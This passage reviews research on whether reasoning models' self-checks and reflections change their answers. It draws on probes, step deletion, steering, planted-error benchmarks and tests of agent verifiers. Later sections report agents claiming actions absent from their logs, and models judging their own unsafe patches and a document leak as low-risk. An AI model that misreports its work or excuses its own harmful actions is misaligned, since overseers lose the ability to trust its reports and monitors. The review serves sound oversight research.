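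The same researchers then tried to improve the models' reflection. They took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut each transcript just after that answer, and added instructions and examples that prompted the model to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change strategy. The models now reached the right answer in 43 cases (69%). They could evidently solve many of these problems, even though their usual checking had not corrected the errors.

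However, the experiment tested the instructions only on 62 wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often they would make a right answer wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was right about 87% of the time in this study. Out of 1,000 answers, correcting 69% of the 130 wrong ones would gain 90 right answers, but that gain would vanish if the instructions also made a little over 10% of the 870 right ones wrong. The experiment also didn't compare the instructions with letting the model try again, which would have corrected some of the 62 answers.

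Other studies have prompted models to check both right and wrong answers, and these checks can make many answers worse. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, five models without built-in reasoning reviewed their own answers. They improved 233 and made 342 worse. In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised the solution for a fault it did not have. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the most common reason (56% of cases) was that the model repeated it.

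More elaborate procedures do not reliably solve this. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested one in which the model writes questions about its own claims, answers them separately and then revises. Errors in molecular formulas fell from 21.7% to 18.8%, while errors about crystal structure went from 5.8% to 6.0%. Repeating the check can reduce accuracy. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that over several rounds models flagged more of their wrong answers but also more of their right ones, and changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

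The method of self-correction does make some difference to how many errors are fixed. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) compared three methods on the same 393 wrong answers from four models. Two existing methods, which ask a model to reflect and revise, corrected 10.2% and 17.3% of the answers. The paper's own method, which uses repeated rounds of checking and correction, corrected 38.7%.

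### Correction or a second chance

A wrong answer that becomes right after reflection may owe nothing to the reflection, because any second attempt has some chance of success. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, studied this on a task with no single right answer. They asked eight leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. These are short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents and not 10. A valid new question had to have both a tempting answer and a correct one, be clear and fairly simple, and not copy an existing test question. Three language models judged the results, and a single objection was enough to fail a question. (Their agreement with human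 graders was only moderate.)

For each failed question, the model learned that it had failed, explained why, wrote itself some advice and tried again. The pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. But if each failed question had simply had another 23% chance, the pass rate would have reached about 41% anyway. The task came in two versions, and the same calculation separates them:

| Task | First pass rate | Expected after a fresh attempt | Observed after reflection |
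|---|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| Find and adapt existing puzzles | 29% | 49% | 60% |

Reflection did no better than this estimate for a fresh attempt when models had to invent questions, but it did better when they could look for existing puzzles. The estimate probably slightly overstates how well fresh attempts would do, since more of the failed questions come from the weaker models. In a more direct comparison within the experiment, a retry with no written advice worked about as well as one guided by keywords or step-by-step instructions, though a retry guided by a written explanation of the failure did somewhat better.

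Of the 567 retries that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the original question. Chance alone would have produced 75%, because a few kinds of failure were so common. The excess of about 11 points is still notable, since the models had just explained what was wrong. In one example, o4-mini wrote that it must not copy from the test and that a well-known question about lily pads was not part of it, then copied that question. On the retry, it gave the same justification and copied the question again.

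Here the judges had already flagged the models' failures. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to separate finding an error from repairing it. Five models received only a verdict of right or wrong on their first answer. This raised accuracy over ordinary self-reflection by between 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 for GPT-4o. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of the answers marked right, which accounted for much of the gain. Some models repaired answers marked wrong more often than others did. A better error detector would therefore help these models partly by stopping them from changing right answers, but it would not be enough to fix the wrong ones.

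### Leaving the checks out

If most rechecks change nothing, a model should be able to skip them and lose little accuracy. Two groups have tried skipping them while leaving the rest of the reasoning in place. *Self-Verification Dilemma* covers checks on intermediate results as well as final answers. In a sample of 1,000 reflective steps, a human annotator found 428 confirmatory rechecks, 54 corrective rechecks and 518 steps that reconsidered the strategy, so about 11% of rechecks fixed something. Under the labelling instructions, a recheck that overlooked a real error still counts as confirmatory, so the 428 include an unknown number of missed errors.

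When a small classifier detects a sentence that begins a recheck, the system suppresses the recheck by inserting a statement that no further checking is needed. A bare "No need to check" sometimes led the model to start checking again, but a firmer statement with an instruction to proceed usually worked. Suppressing every recheck this way made transcripts 11% to 13% shorter and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

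For each new recheck, a selective version finds the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of 10,000 from the same model's earlier work. It suppresses the new recheck only if more than 80% of those 30 were unnecessary. With this version, accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for a third. The mathematics just before a recheck can therefore partly predict whether it is safe to suppress.

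Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, used a simpler signal. They found that when a model is about to reaffirm something already correct, it tends to assign a lower probability to the first word of the reflection, often "Wait". So they prevented the model from writing "wait" whenever its probability was below a threshold. At the threshold they highlight for each of five models, this shortened the output by 8% to 19% and changed average accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Other thresholds gave worse results, and at 0.5 the smallest model lost 2 points of accuracy.

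| What the system removes | Model | Change in length | Change in accuracy (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything after the first answer | Qwen3-8B | −30% | −3.8 | Kang and colleagues |
| All rechecks | Qwen3-8B | −11% | −1.4 | *Self-Verification Dilemma* |
| Rechecks that resemble unnecessary ones | Qwen3-8B | −9% | +0.5 | *Self-Verification Dilemma* |
| All rechecks | QwQ-32B | −13% | −1.7 | *Self-Verification Dilemma* |
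| Rechecks that resemble unnecessary ones | QwQ-32B | −9% | +0.6 | *Self-Verification Dilemma* |
| "Wait" at low probability | QwQ-32B | −9% | −0.1 | Liu and colleagues |

Accuracy fell in the rows where checks were removed indiscriminately, which is evidence that some of the checking was real. The near-zero changes in the other rows are harder to interpret, because accuracy stays the same whether the missing rechecks were empty or redundant. These methods are useful for finding checks that can be skipped without lowering accuracy, but testing whether a model would detect an error requires cases that contain one.

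### Newer models

Nearly all the transcripts studied so far come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the few counts from newer models are more favourable. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2, whose transcripts were three times as long as DeepSeek-R1's. Self-monitoring was now associated with correct answers, unlike in their earlier analysis, but steps that identified the cause of an error were still uncommon.

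*AhaPro* (2026) counts corrections on rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase in pictures. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of its 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of its 101 right ones to wrong ones. This is clearly better than an empty check would produce, but more than three quarters of the wrong answers were not corrected. The count covers only transcripts in which the model went on to check or reason further after its first preferred answer.

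The most informative recent count comes from Luo and colleagues, who tested ten agents on computer tasks in a command-line environment and graded each agent's first complete solution. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and accepted 90% of the right ones. They repaired 49% of the errors they detected, so they caught and fixed roughly three in ten wrong solutions.

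These checks were informative, but only 52% of the solutions that passed were right. Right solutions passed 90% of the time and wrong ones 39% of the time, so a pass multiplied the odds that a solution was right by about 2.3. By Bayes' rule, if that increase brought the share of right solutions to only 52%, about three in ten first solutions were right. An agent's report that all checks passed was decent evidence that its solution was right, but the work usually needed more evidence.

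Accuracy rose by 25 points on average between the first complete solution and the end of the task, compared with at most 3.5 in Kang and colleagues' transcripts. Part of the difference is probably that an agent can run its program and see what happens, whereas a model doing mathematics in its transcript can check its work only by reasoning. The agents also had much more to fix because so many of their first solutions were wrong, and an agent may treat its first complete solution as a draft.

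For many of the strongest models, outsiders have no full transcripts in which to count self-checks. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) measured how often models wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" while following paths in images. For GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, it had to use the reasoning summaries that the companies provide. These summaries may well leave out the rechecks that changed nothing, which are the ones at issue here.

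Even a complete transcript shows only what the model wrote and in what order. If an answer changes after a paragraph of checking, the paragraph may have caused the change, or the model may have been about to change it anyway. If the answer stays the same, counting doesn't show whether the check would have reached a different verdict had there been an error. Finding out requires an intervention, such as deleting or altering the reasoning steps and seeing whether the answer changes as a result.

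## Removing steps and reading activations to see whether a check does any work

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript in which a model works out the side of an octagon cut from a ten-inch square. It gets 10√2 − 10, or 4.14 inches. Then it writes "Wait", takes √2 to eight decimal places and gets 4.14 again. A count of changed answers would record this as one more confirmatory reflection. Researchers use three methods to find out whether the second calculation affected the model's answer.

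One test is to change or remove the step. An experimenter changes a number in the second calculation, or deletes the calculation, then gives the edited transcript back to the model and asks for the answer. If the answer changes, or the model becomes less confident in it, the model was using that step. Some experiments make the model answer immediately, while others let it continue reasoning first, so it can detect the change.

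Another test is to cut the transcript just before "Wait" and add a phrase such as "The final result is", so the model has to answer immediately. If it already gives 4.14 with full confidence, it did not need the recheck to reach that answer. Cutting after each sentence shows when the answer first appears and whether it changes later.

The remaining method leaves the text unchanged. Researchers record the model's activations partway through many transcripts and train a probe to predict the model's final answer from them. If the probe can predict the answer from activations recorded before "Wait", those activations already contained information about the answer. But a probe doesn't change the model's computation, so it cannot show by itself whether the model uses that information.

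### The True-Thinking Score

Altering only the check is an unfair test of it, because a recheck repeats a result that the earlier steps already support. The answer may stay the same even if the model would have relied on the recheck had the earlier steps been wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore alter each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also changed. They add or subtract up to 3 from the numbers, and delete the step under test if it has no numbers.

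After each version, they force an answer and record the probability P that the model gives to its original final answer. The True-Thinking Score is

½ (|P₁₁ − P₁₀| + |P₀₁ − P₀₀|),

where the first subscript is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered, and the second does the same for the step under test. Suppose the model gives 4.14 a probability of 98% when everything is intact and 97% when only the recheck is altered. With the earlier steps altered, it gives 4.14 a probability of 75% if the recheck is intact and 5% if it isn't. The differences are 0.01 and 0.70, so the score is 0.355, although the first difference alone would have suggested that the recheck was useless. If the probability were 5% in both of the last two cases, the score would be 0.005, and the recheck would have been no help just when the model needed it. In the octagon transcript, every step of the recheck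 scored below 0.005.

Most steps of any kind score low. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's transcripts, the average step score on AIME problems was about 0.03, with 6.4% of steps above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Among self-verification steps, about 12% scored below 0.005 for the Qwen model and 21% for Nemotron, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These are minorities, but the threshold is very strict. A score of 0.005 means that altering the check changes the model's confidence by half a percentage point on average, and a check can score several times that and still contribute very little.

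The score also depends on how models treat finished text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that small Qwen models build up their answers gradually while writing, but tend to copy the stated answer when given a completed chain of reasoning. If the altered part of the octagon transcript includes "So, 5.14 inches", the model may repeat that figure and ignore a sound recheck below it, even though the same model might have used the recheck while writing it.

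### Making a model use its own check

If the score picks out a real difference inside the model, changing the model's activations should change how much it uses a step. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of steps that scored at least 0.9 and those of steps that scored zero, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction in activation space. Adding this direction to the activations over the words of a step should make the model use the step more, and subtracting it should make the model use the step less.

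They first took cases where the model gave the right answer despite an altered step. Adding the direction made the Qwen model follow the error and give a wrong answer in 55% of cases on AMC problems, from another American competition. Adding a random direction of the same size had this effect in 4% of cases. They then took cases where an altered step had misled the model. Subtracting the direction restored the right answer in 56% of cases, compared with 27% for a random direction.

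The evidence is weaker for the other models. In the first test, Llama gave a wrong answer in only 18% of the AMC cases, fewer than the 25% that Zhao and colleagues got by increasing its attention to the altered step. In the second test, Nemotron recovered in 91% of AIME cases, but random directions led to recovery in 76%, so much of the effect probably came from disturbing the bad step in any way. All these figures are also for whichever layer of the network gave the strongest effect.

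Zhao and colleagues also tested self-checks that had scored near zero but contained enough correct work to reach the right answer. They altered the earlier steps so that the model gave a wrong answer despite the check, then added the direction over the check's words. At the best layer, this restored the right answer in about half of the cases, so the model could use the work in the check but ordinarily didn't.

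Steering would not be a good remedy for empty checks, because it makes the model rely more on a passage whether the passage is right or wrong, and it made the model follow errors that it had been ignoring. It does help with interpreting low scores. In a test on Nemotron, Zhao and colleagues could produce almost no steering effect with steps that scored between 0 and 0.03, which suggests that these steps influence the model about as little as steps that score zero. The share of self-checks that have almost no effect may therefore be well above the 12% and 21% that score below the stricter threshold.

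### Knowing the answer before reasoning about it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied whole responses by two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used a corrected version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions that often require several steps of reasoning. At each point in a transcript, they tried to predict the model's final answer by using a probe, forcing the model to answer, and using a monitor. The monitor was a separate language model that saw only the text so far and had to say which answer, if any, the text pointed to.

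On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were fairly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. In one transcript, R1 writes that it needs to "recall the term" New World Order and goes through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in R1's final answer was over 90% before the reasoning began and did not change.

To measure this, Boppana and colleagues define a performativity rate. They divide each transcript into twentieths, fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and average the difference between the two curves' slopes. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over the transcript and the monitor's from 35% to 95%, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.60, and the rate is 0.45. A rate near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model arrives at it.

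| Model | Questions | Probe vs monitor | Forced answer vs monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is very large for R1 but smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on hard questions is still about half its rate on easy ones. The rate compares slopes, not levels, so it would be zero if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, even though the activations would always hold more information about the answer than the text did. Some of the monitor's slowness on MMLU also comes from its instructions, which were to answer "N/A" unless the text clearly favoured an option.

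A more basic objection is that a probe that seems to have found the model's decision may have found only the next few words. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one probe to predict the final answer and another to predict the candidate that the model was about to mention. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle, the probes could read the next mention 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, which is close to chance. But when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a different kind of probe, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. This makes the objection less serious for Boppana and colleagues' MMLU results, which the forced answers also support.

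A model may not have finished deciding even when an early prediction of its answer is correct. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the answer a model would give if asked directly kept changing during its reasoning, and usually became reliably correct only near the end. Models also differ in when a decision can be read from their activations. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or abstain, probes on activations did no better than a prediction from text alone for the first three quarters of the reasoning, and became accurate only at the end.

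### Backtracking and real uncertainty

The second half of *Reasoning Theater*, by contrast, suggests that moments such as "Wait" and "I see now" are not an act. If they were, they should be just as common when the model is sure of its answer. Boppana and colleagues had a language model label each step that backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. They then separated out the responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout, which included 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses.

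R1's confident responses had 0.020 such moments per step, and its other responses had 0.045. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. The difference was larger for some kinds, such as announced realisations, which GPT-OSS made six times as often per step when it was less sure. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such moments appear "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief, and that they reflect real uncertainty.

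The per-step rates differ by only about two to one. However, R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that its confident responses contained about 28% of the steps and only 15% of these moments. The same calculation for GPT-OSS gives 16% of the steps and 10% of the moments. So most backtracking does happen in less confident responses, partly because most of the reasoning happens there too. "Less confident" is also broader than "large shift", since it includes responses in which the model's confidence began at 70% and rose smoothly.

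Individual transcripts can be more convincing than the rates. In one, R1 was asked what a print statement would output in Python 3. It first reasoned with Python 2 syntax, and the probe's confidence in the resulting answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered how the two versions differ and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. This was a real check, even though the test was supposedly easy. Stopping the reasoning at 90% confidence would have prevented the correction.

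Boppana and colleagues also looked for a consistent order of events, such as a shift in the probe followed within ten steps by a change of mind in the text. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered twice as often after a shift, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS showed a different pattern. The trends also changed with the size of the window. Changes of mind in the text tend to occur in uncertain responses, but the experiment did not establish whether they cause the change in belief or only reflect it.

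### What happens after the answer settles

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, followed nine models step by step through seven sets of problems. They applied each model's own output layer to its intermediate activations (the logit lens), which doesn't require training a probe. They counted a model as committed when the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and the text as having arrived once it had mentioned that answer. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the 168,302 mismatches, 58.0% were what the study calls confabulated steps, in which the text continues but the logit-lens reading hardly changes.

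Replacing the text of these steps changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing other steps lowered it more. Cutting transcripts at a confabulated step also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random one. The replacement test is better evidence, because a random cut will often fall before the model has worked out the answer.

Li and colleagues state several limits. Their measure tracks when an answer becomes readable, not what a step means, and it may miss beliefs encoded across several words. The categories overlap, and 68% of mismatched steps in one sample fit more than one. All nine models are open and have between 7 and 32 billion parameters. "Confabulated" is only a label for the pattern, and such steps may have a function that the measure does not detect. A more serious limit for studying checks is that the measure detects only the correct answer.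 It can't distinguish a model that has firmly settled on a wrong answer from one that is undecided, so the study can't show how often a recheck failed to correct a mistake.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, track the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. They forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and found that its confidence usually jumps at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 typically reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, the models often expressed doubt and rechecked their answers, but the answers stayed the same. Before it, they sometimes gave a different answer with high confidence and later changed it.

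Scalena and colleagues also corrupted numbers in the GPT-OSS transcripts on AIME problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and in 61% when they changed 20% of those before it and removed the later text. Changing half of the numbers lowered these figures to 72% and 27%. The later text therefore mattered much less than the earlier text, though the model evidently did not ignore it.

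*ReasoningFlow* (2026) suggests that researchers who look only at checks after an answer miss most of the checking. It reports an average of 19.1 checks on intermediate steps per transcript, compared with 6.1 on a finished answer. When the intermediate checks led to a correction, the corrected step was more likely than the original to be right and to contribute to the final answer.

### Do the two main papers disagree?

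In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao and colleagues ask whether the answer depends on a particular recheck, while in *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues ask whether rechecks are more common in responses where the model is unsure. Their conclusions about the word "Wait" seem opposed, but both could be true, because a model could easily write more rechecks when it is unsure and then make no use of many of them.

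The two papers also count different things as rechecks. The instructions for labelling backtracking in *Reasoning Theater* were to be conservative and flag only genuine changes of course. A routine recalculation like the one in the octagon transcript would probably not qualify, but Zhao and colleagues found that this kind of step has almost no effect. The finding that changes of course are mostly sincere is therefore weak evidence about the far more common recheck that changes nothing.

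The two studies appear to disagree about the effect of difficulty. Zhao and colleagues found as many idle steps on AIME as on easier mathematics, while Boppana and colleagues found much more genuine reasoning on hard questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests how both could be right. It finds that responses to AIME problems almost always contain at least one step that affects the outcome, and that responses to easier problems contain one less often. A long transcript can therefore depend on a few crucial steps even if most of the others do nothing.

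Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depends more on the model family than on difficulty. But they had removed every question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and such questions probably account for much of the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The papers also tested different models, and the steering experiments used models far smaller than R1. The safest reading is that a model's reasoning is most likely to be for show when it could have answered without any, and that even necessary reasoning contains many rechecks that do not affect the answer.

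### Why an idle step may still be a fair check

The octagon recheck confirmed a right answer, so it may have been a real but redundant check rather than an empty one. The three methods would give the same results in either case. Deleting the recheck would leave the answer unchanged, stopping the reasoning before it would produce the same answer, and a probe would find that answer in the activations before the recheck began.

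With the commitment boundary, this is partly a matter of definition. If a recheck overturns the answer and the new one lasts, the large jump in confidence occurs at the recheck, so the recheck becomes the boundary. Only rechecks that fail to overturn anything can come after it. This is an advantage in *Drop the Act* (2026), which uses a similar measure to reward models for leaving out performative reasoning. In one of its examples, a model answers 1,200, notices an omission and corrects the answer to 200. Only the restatements after the correction count as performative.

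The True-Thinking Score comes closer to testing the check itself, because it also alters the earlier steps. But the model wrote the recheck when those steps were right, and the recheck's wording stays fixed when they are altered. The experiment therefore shows whether the model relies on an existing recheck, but not what recheck it would have written if its first answer had been 5.14. The model might have recalculated the side and found the error, or it might have written "5.14 again, so that's confirmed".

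To settle this, researchers could collect transcripts with wrong first answers and others with right ones, have the model write a new recheck for each, and compare how often it flags the wrong answers with how often it flags the right ones. Forcing an answer before and after each recheck would show whether the answer changed in between, and a probe could show whether the right answer was already readable from the model's activations before it wrote "Wait".

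Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a partial version of this test. They took transcripts that led to right answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The rates on MMLU and the harder tasks were lower, at 2.7% and 16.8%, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's transcripts, though Jia and Mu selected its transcripts differently.

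A model can reach the right final answer without noticing the error, by carrying on as if the altered step were not there. Jia and Mu had a language model sort Gemma's recoveries into explicit corrections and silent bypasses, using four versions of the instructions. The share labelled silent ranged from 4% to 89%, and the version that gave 89% agreed best with human annotators. Gemma therefore seems to have recovered mostly by ignoring the errors. The experiment also used only problems that the model had already solved, so it did not test how well models catch errors that come from their own misunderstandings.

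## Giving AI checkers work with known errors

Planting known errors lets an experimenter measure how often a checker rejects flawed work and how often it rejects sound work. Together, these rates distinguish an empty check, whose verdict doesn't depend on the work, from a redundant one. Deleting a recheck from a transcript can't distinguish them. For example, a checker that finds 60 of 100 planted bugs could be useful or empty. If it also rejects 60 of 100 sound programs, it is empty, but if it rejects only 10 of them, its verdict clearly depends on the work.

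### Matched pairs

The sound and faulty work should differ only in the fault. Otherwise a checker could score well for the wrong reason, for example by rejecting long programs when the faulty ones are longer. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built 637 matched pairs from recorded sessions in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a personal assistant in a simulated environment. Each session includes the user's request, a log of the agent's actions and their results, its final reply, and the data it left behind. The researchers edited one version to create a fault, kept a matching version without it, and asked checkers whether each version met a criterion that the fault should affect.

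To simulate an agent that reports work it never did, researchers added a sentence to the final reply claiming an action that was not in the log. They also added a sentence to the control, claiming an action that was in the log, so a checker would do no better by distrusting every such claim. For another kind of fault, they deleted a successful action from the log and asked the checker whether the action had taken place. They left out sessions where an identical action elsewhere in the log would still have satisfied the criterion.

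There are 13 kinds of fault, with 49 pairs each. The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, averaged over the kinds. In 12 of them, the two versions in each pair should get opposite verdicts, so a checker that always gives the same verdict scores zero. The exception is a service failure that was not the agent's fault, where the agent should pass in both versions. A checker that always answers "met" gets full marks on that kind and scores 0.08 overall.

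| Checker | Evidence beyond the final reply | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Log and final data | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Autorubric, given the log | Log | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf, given the log | Log and final data | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Log and final data | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
| Gandalf | Final data | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the data | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
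| Autorubric | None | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

All seven checkers used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so their results differ because of the evidence they had and how they used it. Many of the faults appear only in the log, so a checker without it sees two identical versions and has no basis for different verdicts. Gandalf and Archipelago did hardly better overall than a checker that always answers "met", but Archipelago scored a perfect 1.00 on cases where the agent saved something and the data did not change.

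Access to the log was not always enough. When the final data contradicted the agent's report, Gandalf with the log scored −0.27, meaning it flagged more of the sound versions than of the faulty ones. Sauron, the system Sanayei and colleagues built, scored 0.90. One part of Sauron proposes factual claims and lists where the evidence for them is. Another part checks each claim against its source, and the verdict must be based on claims that pass.

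The 97% detection rate comes from a test in which each criterion was about the planted fault, so the checker was told where to look. Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron on 148 recorded sessions in which annotators had marked 841 real errors of 21 kinds. It found 73% of the marked places in general assistant tasks and 43% in software tasks, but it also named the right kind of error in only 44% and 10% of them, respectively. The drop suggests that a user who asks only "is anything wrong here?" should expect a detection rate much lower than 97%. It doesn't measure how much easier planted errors are to find than real ones, because the second test was harder in several ways.

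### The same error in the model's own reply

An experimenter can also keep the error the same and change where it appears. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 open models without built-in reasoning the same wrong answers in two positions. In one version of Tsui's example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, and the model corrects the user at length. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue its own reply, which already begins with "The answer is 3." There, the model ends the reply without correcting the error. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with an inserted mistake, and 448 solutions with mistakes that language models actually made.

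Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

A model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. For example, Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode off reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without "Wait" and 79.3% with it. With reasoning mode on, it reached 89.4%.

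A model that corrects an error for a user must be able to recognise it, and "Wait" does not identify the error. Tsui therefore concludes that these models can correct such errors but do not do so habitually. The habit probably comes from training data. In ordinary collections of example conversations, the median example has no words such as "Wait" or "However", while in two large collections written by reasoning models the medians are 30 and 170. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

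However, the blind spot is a ratio, so a model with a small one may still correct few errors. After the extra training, the Llama model still corrected only 36% of the school mathematics mistakes in its own reply, compared with 56% of those in the user's message. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it cannot measure how often models flag correct work as wrong. "Wait" may also lead models to abandon right answers, as happened when the models in *MatSciBench* reviewed their own work.

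The evidence that habit is the problem is weaker for mistakes that models make themselves. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. They were able to correct at least that share, but a lack of either ability or habit could explain the rest. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that strong models' errors are harder to self-correct because they are deeper. In its tests, two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one.

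### A mathematical account of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to explain why a model's own errors are harder for it to correct. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's activations. Each step of writing has a matrix that describes how the disturbance passes to the next step, and the product of these matrices describes its effect over the whole text. The spectral radius of this product, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. When the product acts on the disturbance repeatedly, the disturbance dies out if ρ is below 1 and can grow if ρ is above 1.

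Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then makes its own continuation look likely. Their estimates fit this prediction. Two conventionally trained models had ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots above 60%, while two reasoning models had ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10%.

Petrova and Vejsiu's explanation of "Wait" is much less convincing. In the theory, a word triggers correction if the relative size of the disturbance it causes exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). They estimate this size at 0.243 for "Wait" and compare it with 0.026, the threshold for ρ = 0.95. But at ρ = 0.95, the theory predicts no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. At ρ = 1.31, the threshold is negative, and they acknowledge that it has no meaning once ρ reaches 1.

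The proof also treats the user's error as text and the model's own error as a disturbance inside the network, but Tsui inserted both as text. The training-data explanation has better support because the blind spot shrank when Tsui changed the data.

Tsui also looked for the cause in the activations of two small models, by taking the average difference between activations for errors in the user's position and errors in the model's own. Shifting the activations along this difference, towards the user's position, made the models correct more of their own errors. The word "Wait" hardly shifted the activations in this direction, so there seem to be at least two ways to trigger a correction.

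### Rating one's own actions

Tsui's models had to start checking without being asked. A model that does check may still be too lenient. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by always asking for a verdict, using ten models and four datasets on coding and tool use. The models rated the correctness of patches for real software problems, and the security of patches written after hidden code comments had led the model to do something unsafe. They also rated the risk of actions in 200 computer-use situations, such as phishing emails, and in a simulation where the model could leak confidential documents.

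The same action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation or in the model's own earlier turn. In a third version, the model wrote the action and the rating in one reply. In the part of the study on patch correctness, the software's own tests showed which patches worked, so the errors were real.

When rating patches in a new conversation, models rated a working patch higher than a failing one in 99% of comparisons (counting ties as half). This fell to 92% when the patch appeared in the model's earlier turn and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it appeared as their own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation,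 but 0 after it had leaked them itself. Equally extreme shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

Telling a model who had written a patch had little effect on how the model rated it. In new conversations, Khullar and colleagues told models that they had written an unsafe patch themselves, told them that another model had written it, or didn't mention its origin. Each model's average ratings in these three conditions typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias came from the patch's position in the conversation, and it was usually much stronger when the model had actually written the patch.

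### Why fixed examples flatter a monitor

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches written by GPT-5, the figure stayed at 99% even when the patches appeared in Claude's own earlier turn. Developers who want a model to monitor its own actions can therefore overestimate how well it will do. They often test it on a fixed collection of good and bad actions, inserted as if the model had taken them. The model does very well on this test because it took none of those actions, but in use it will rate its own actions and be more lenient.

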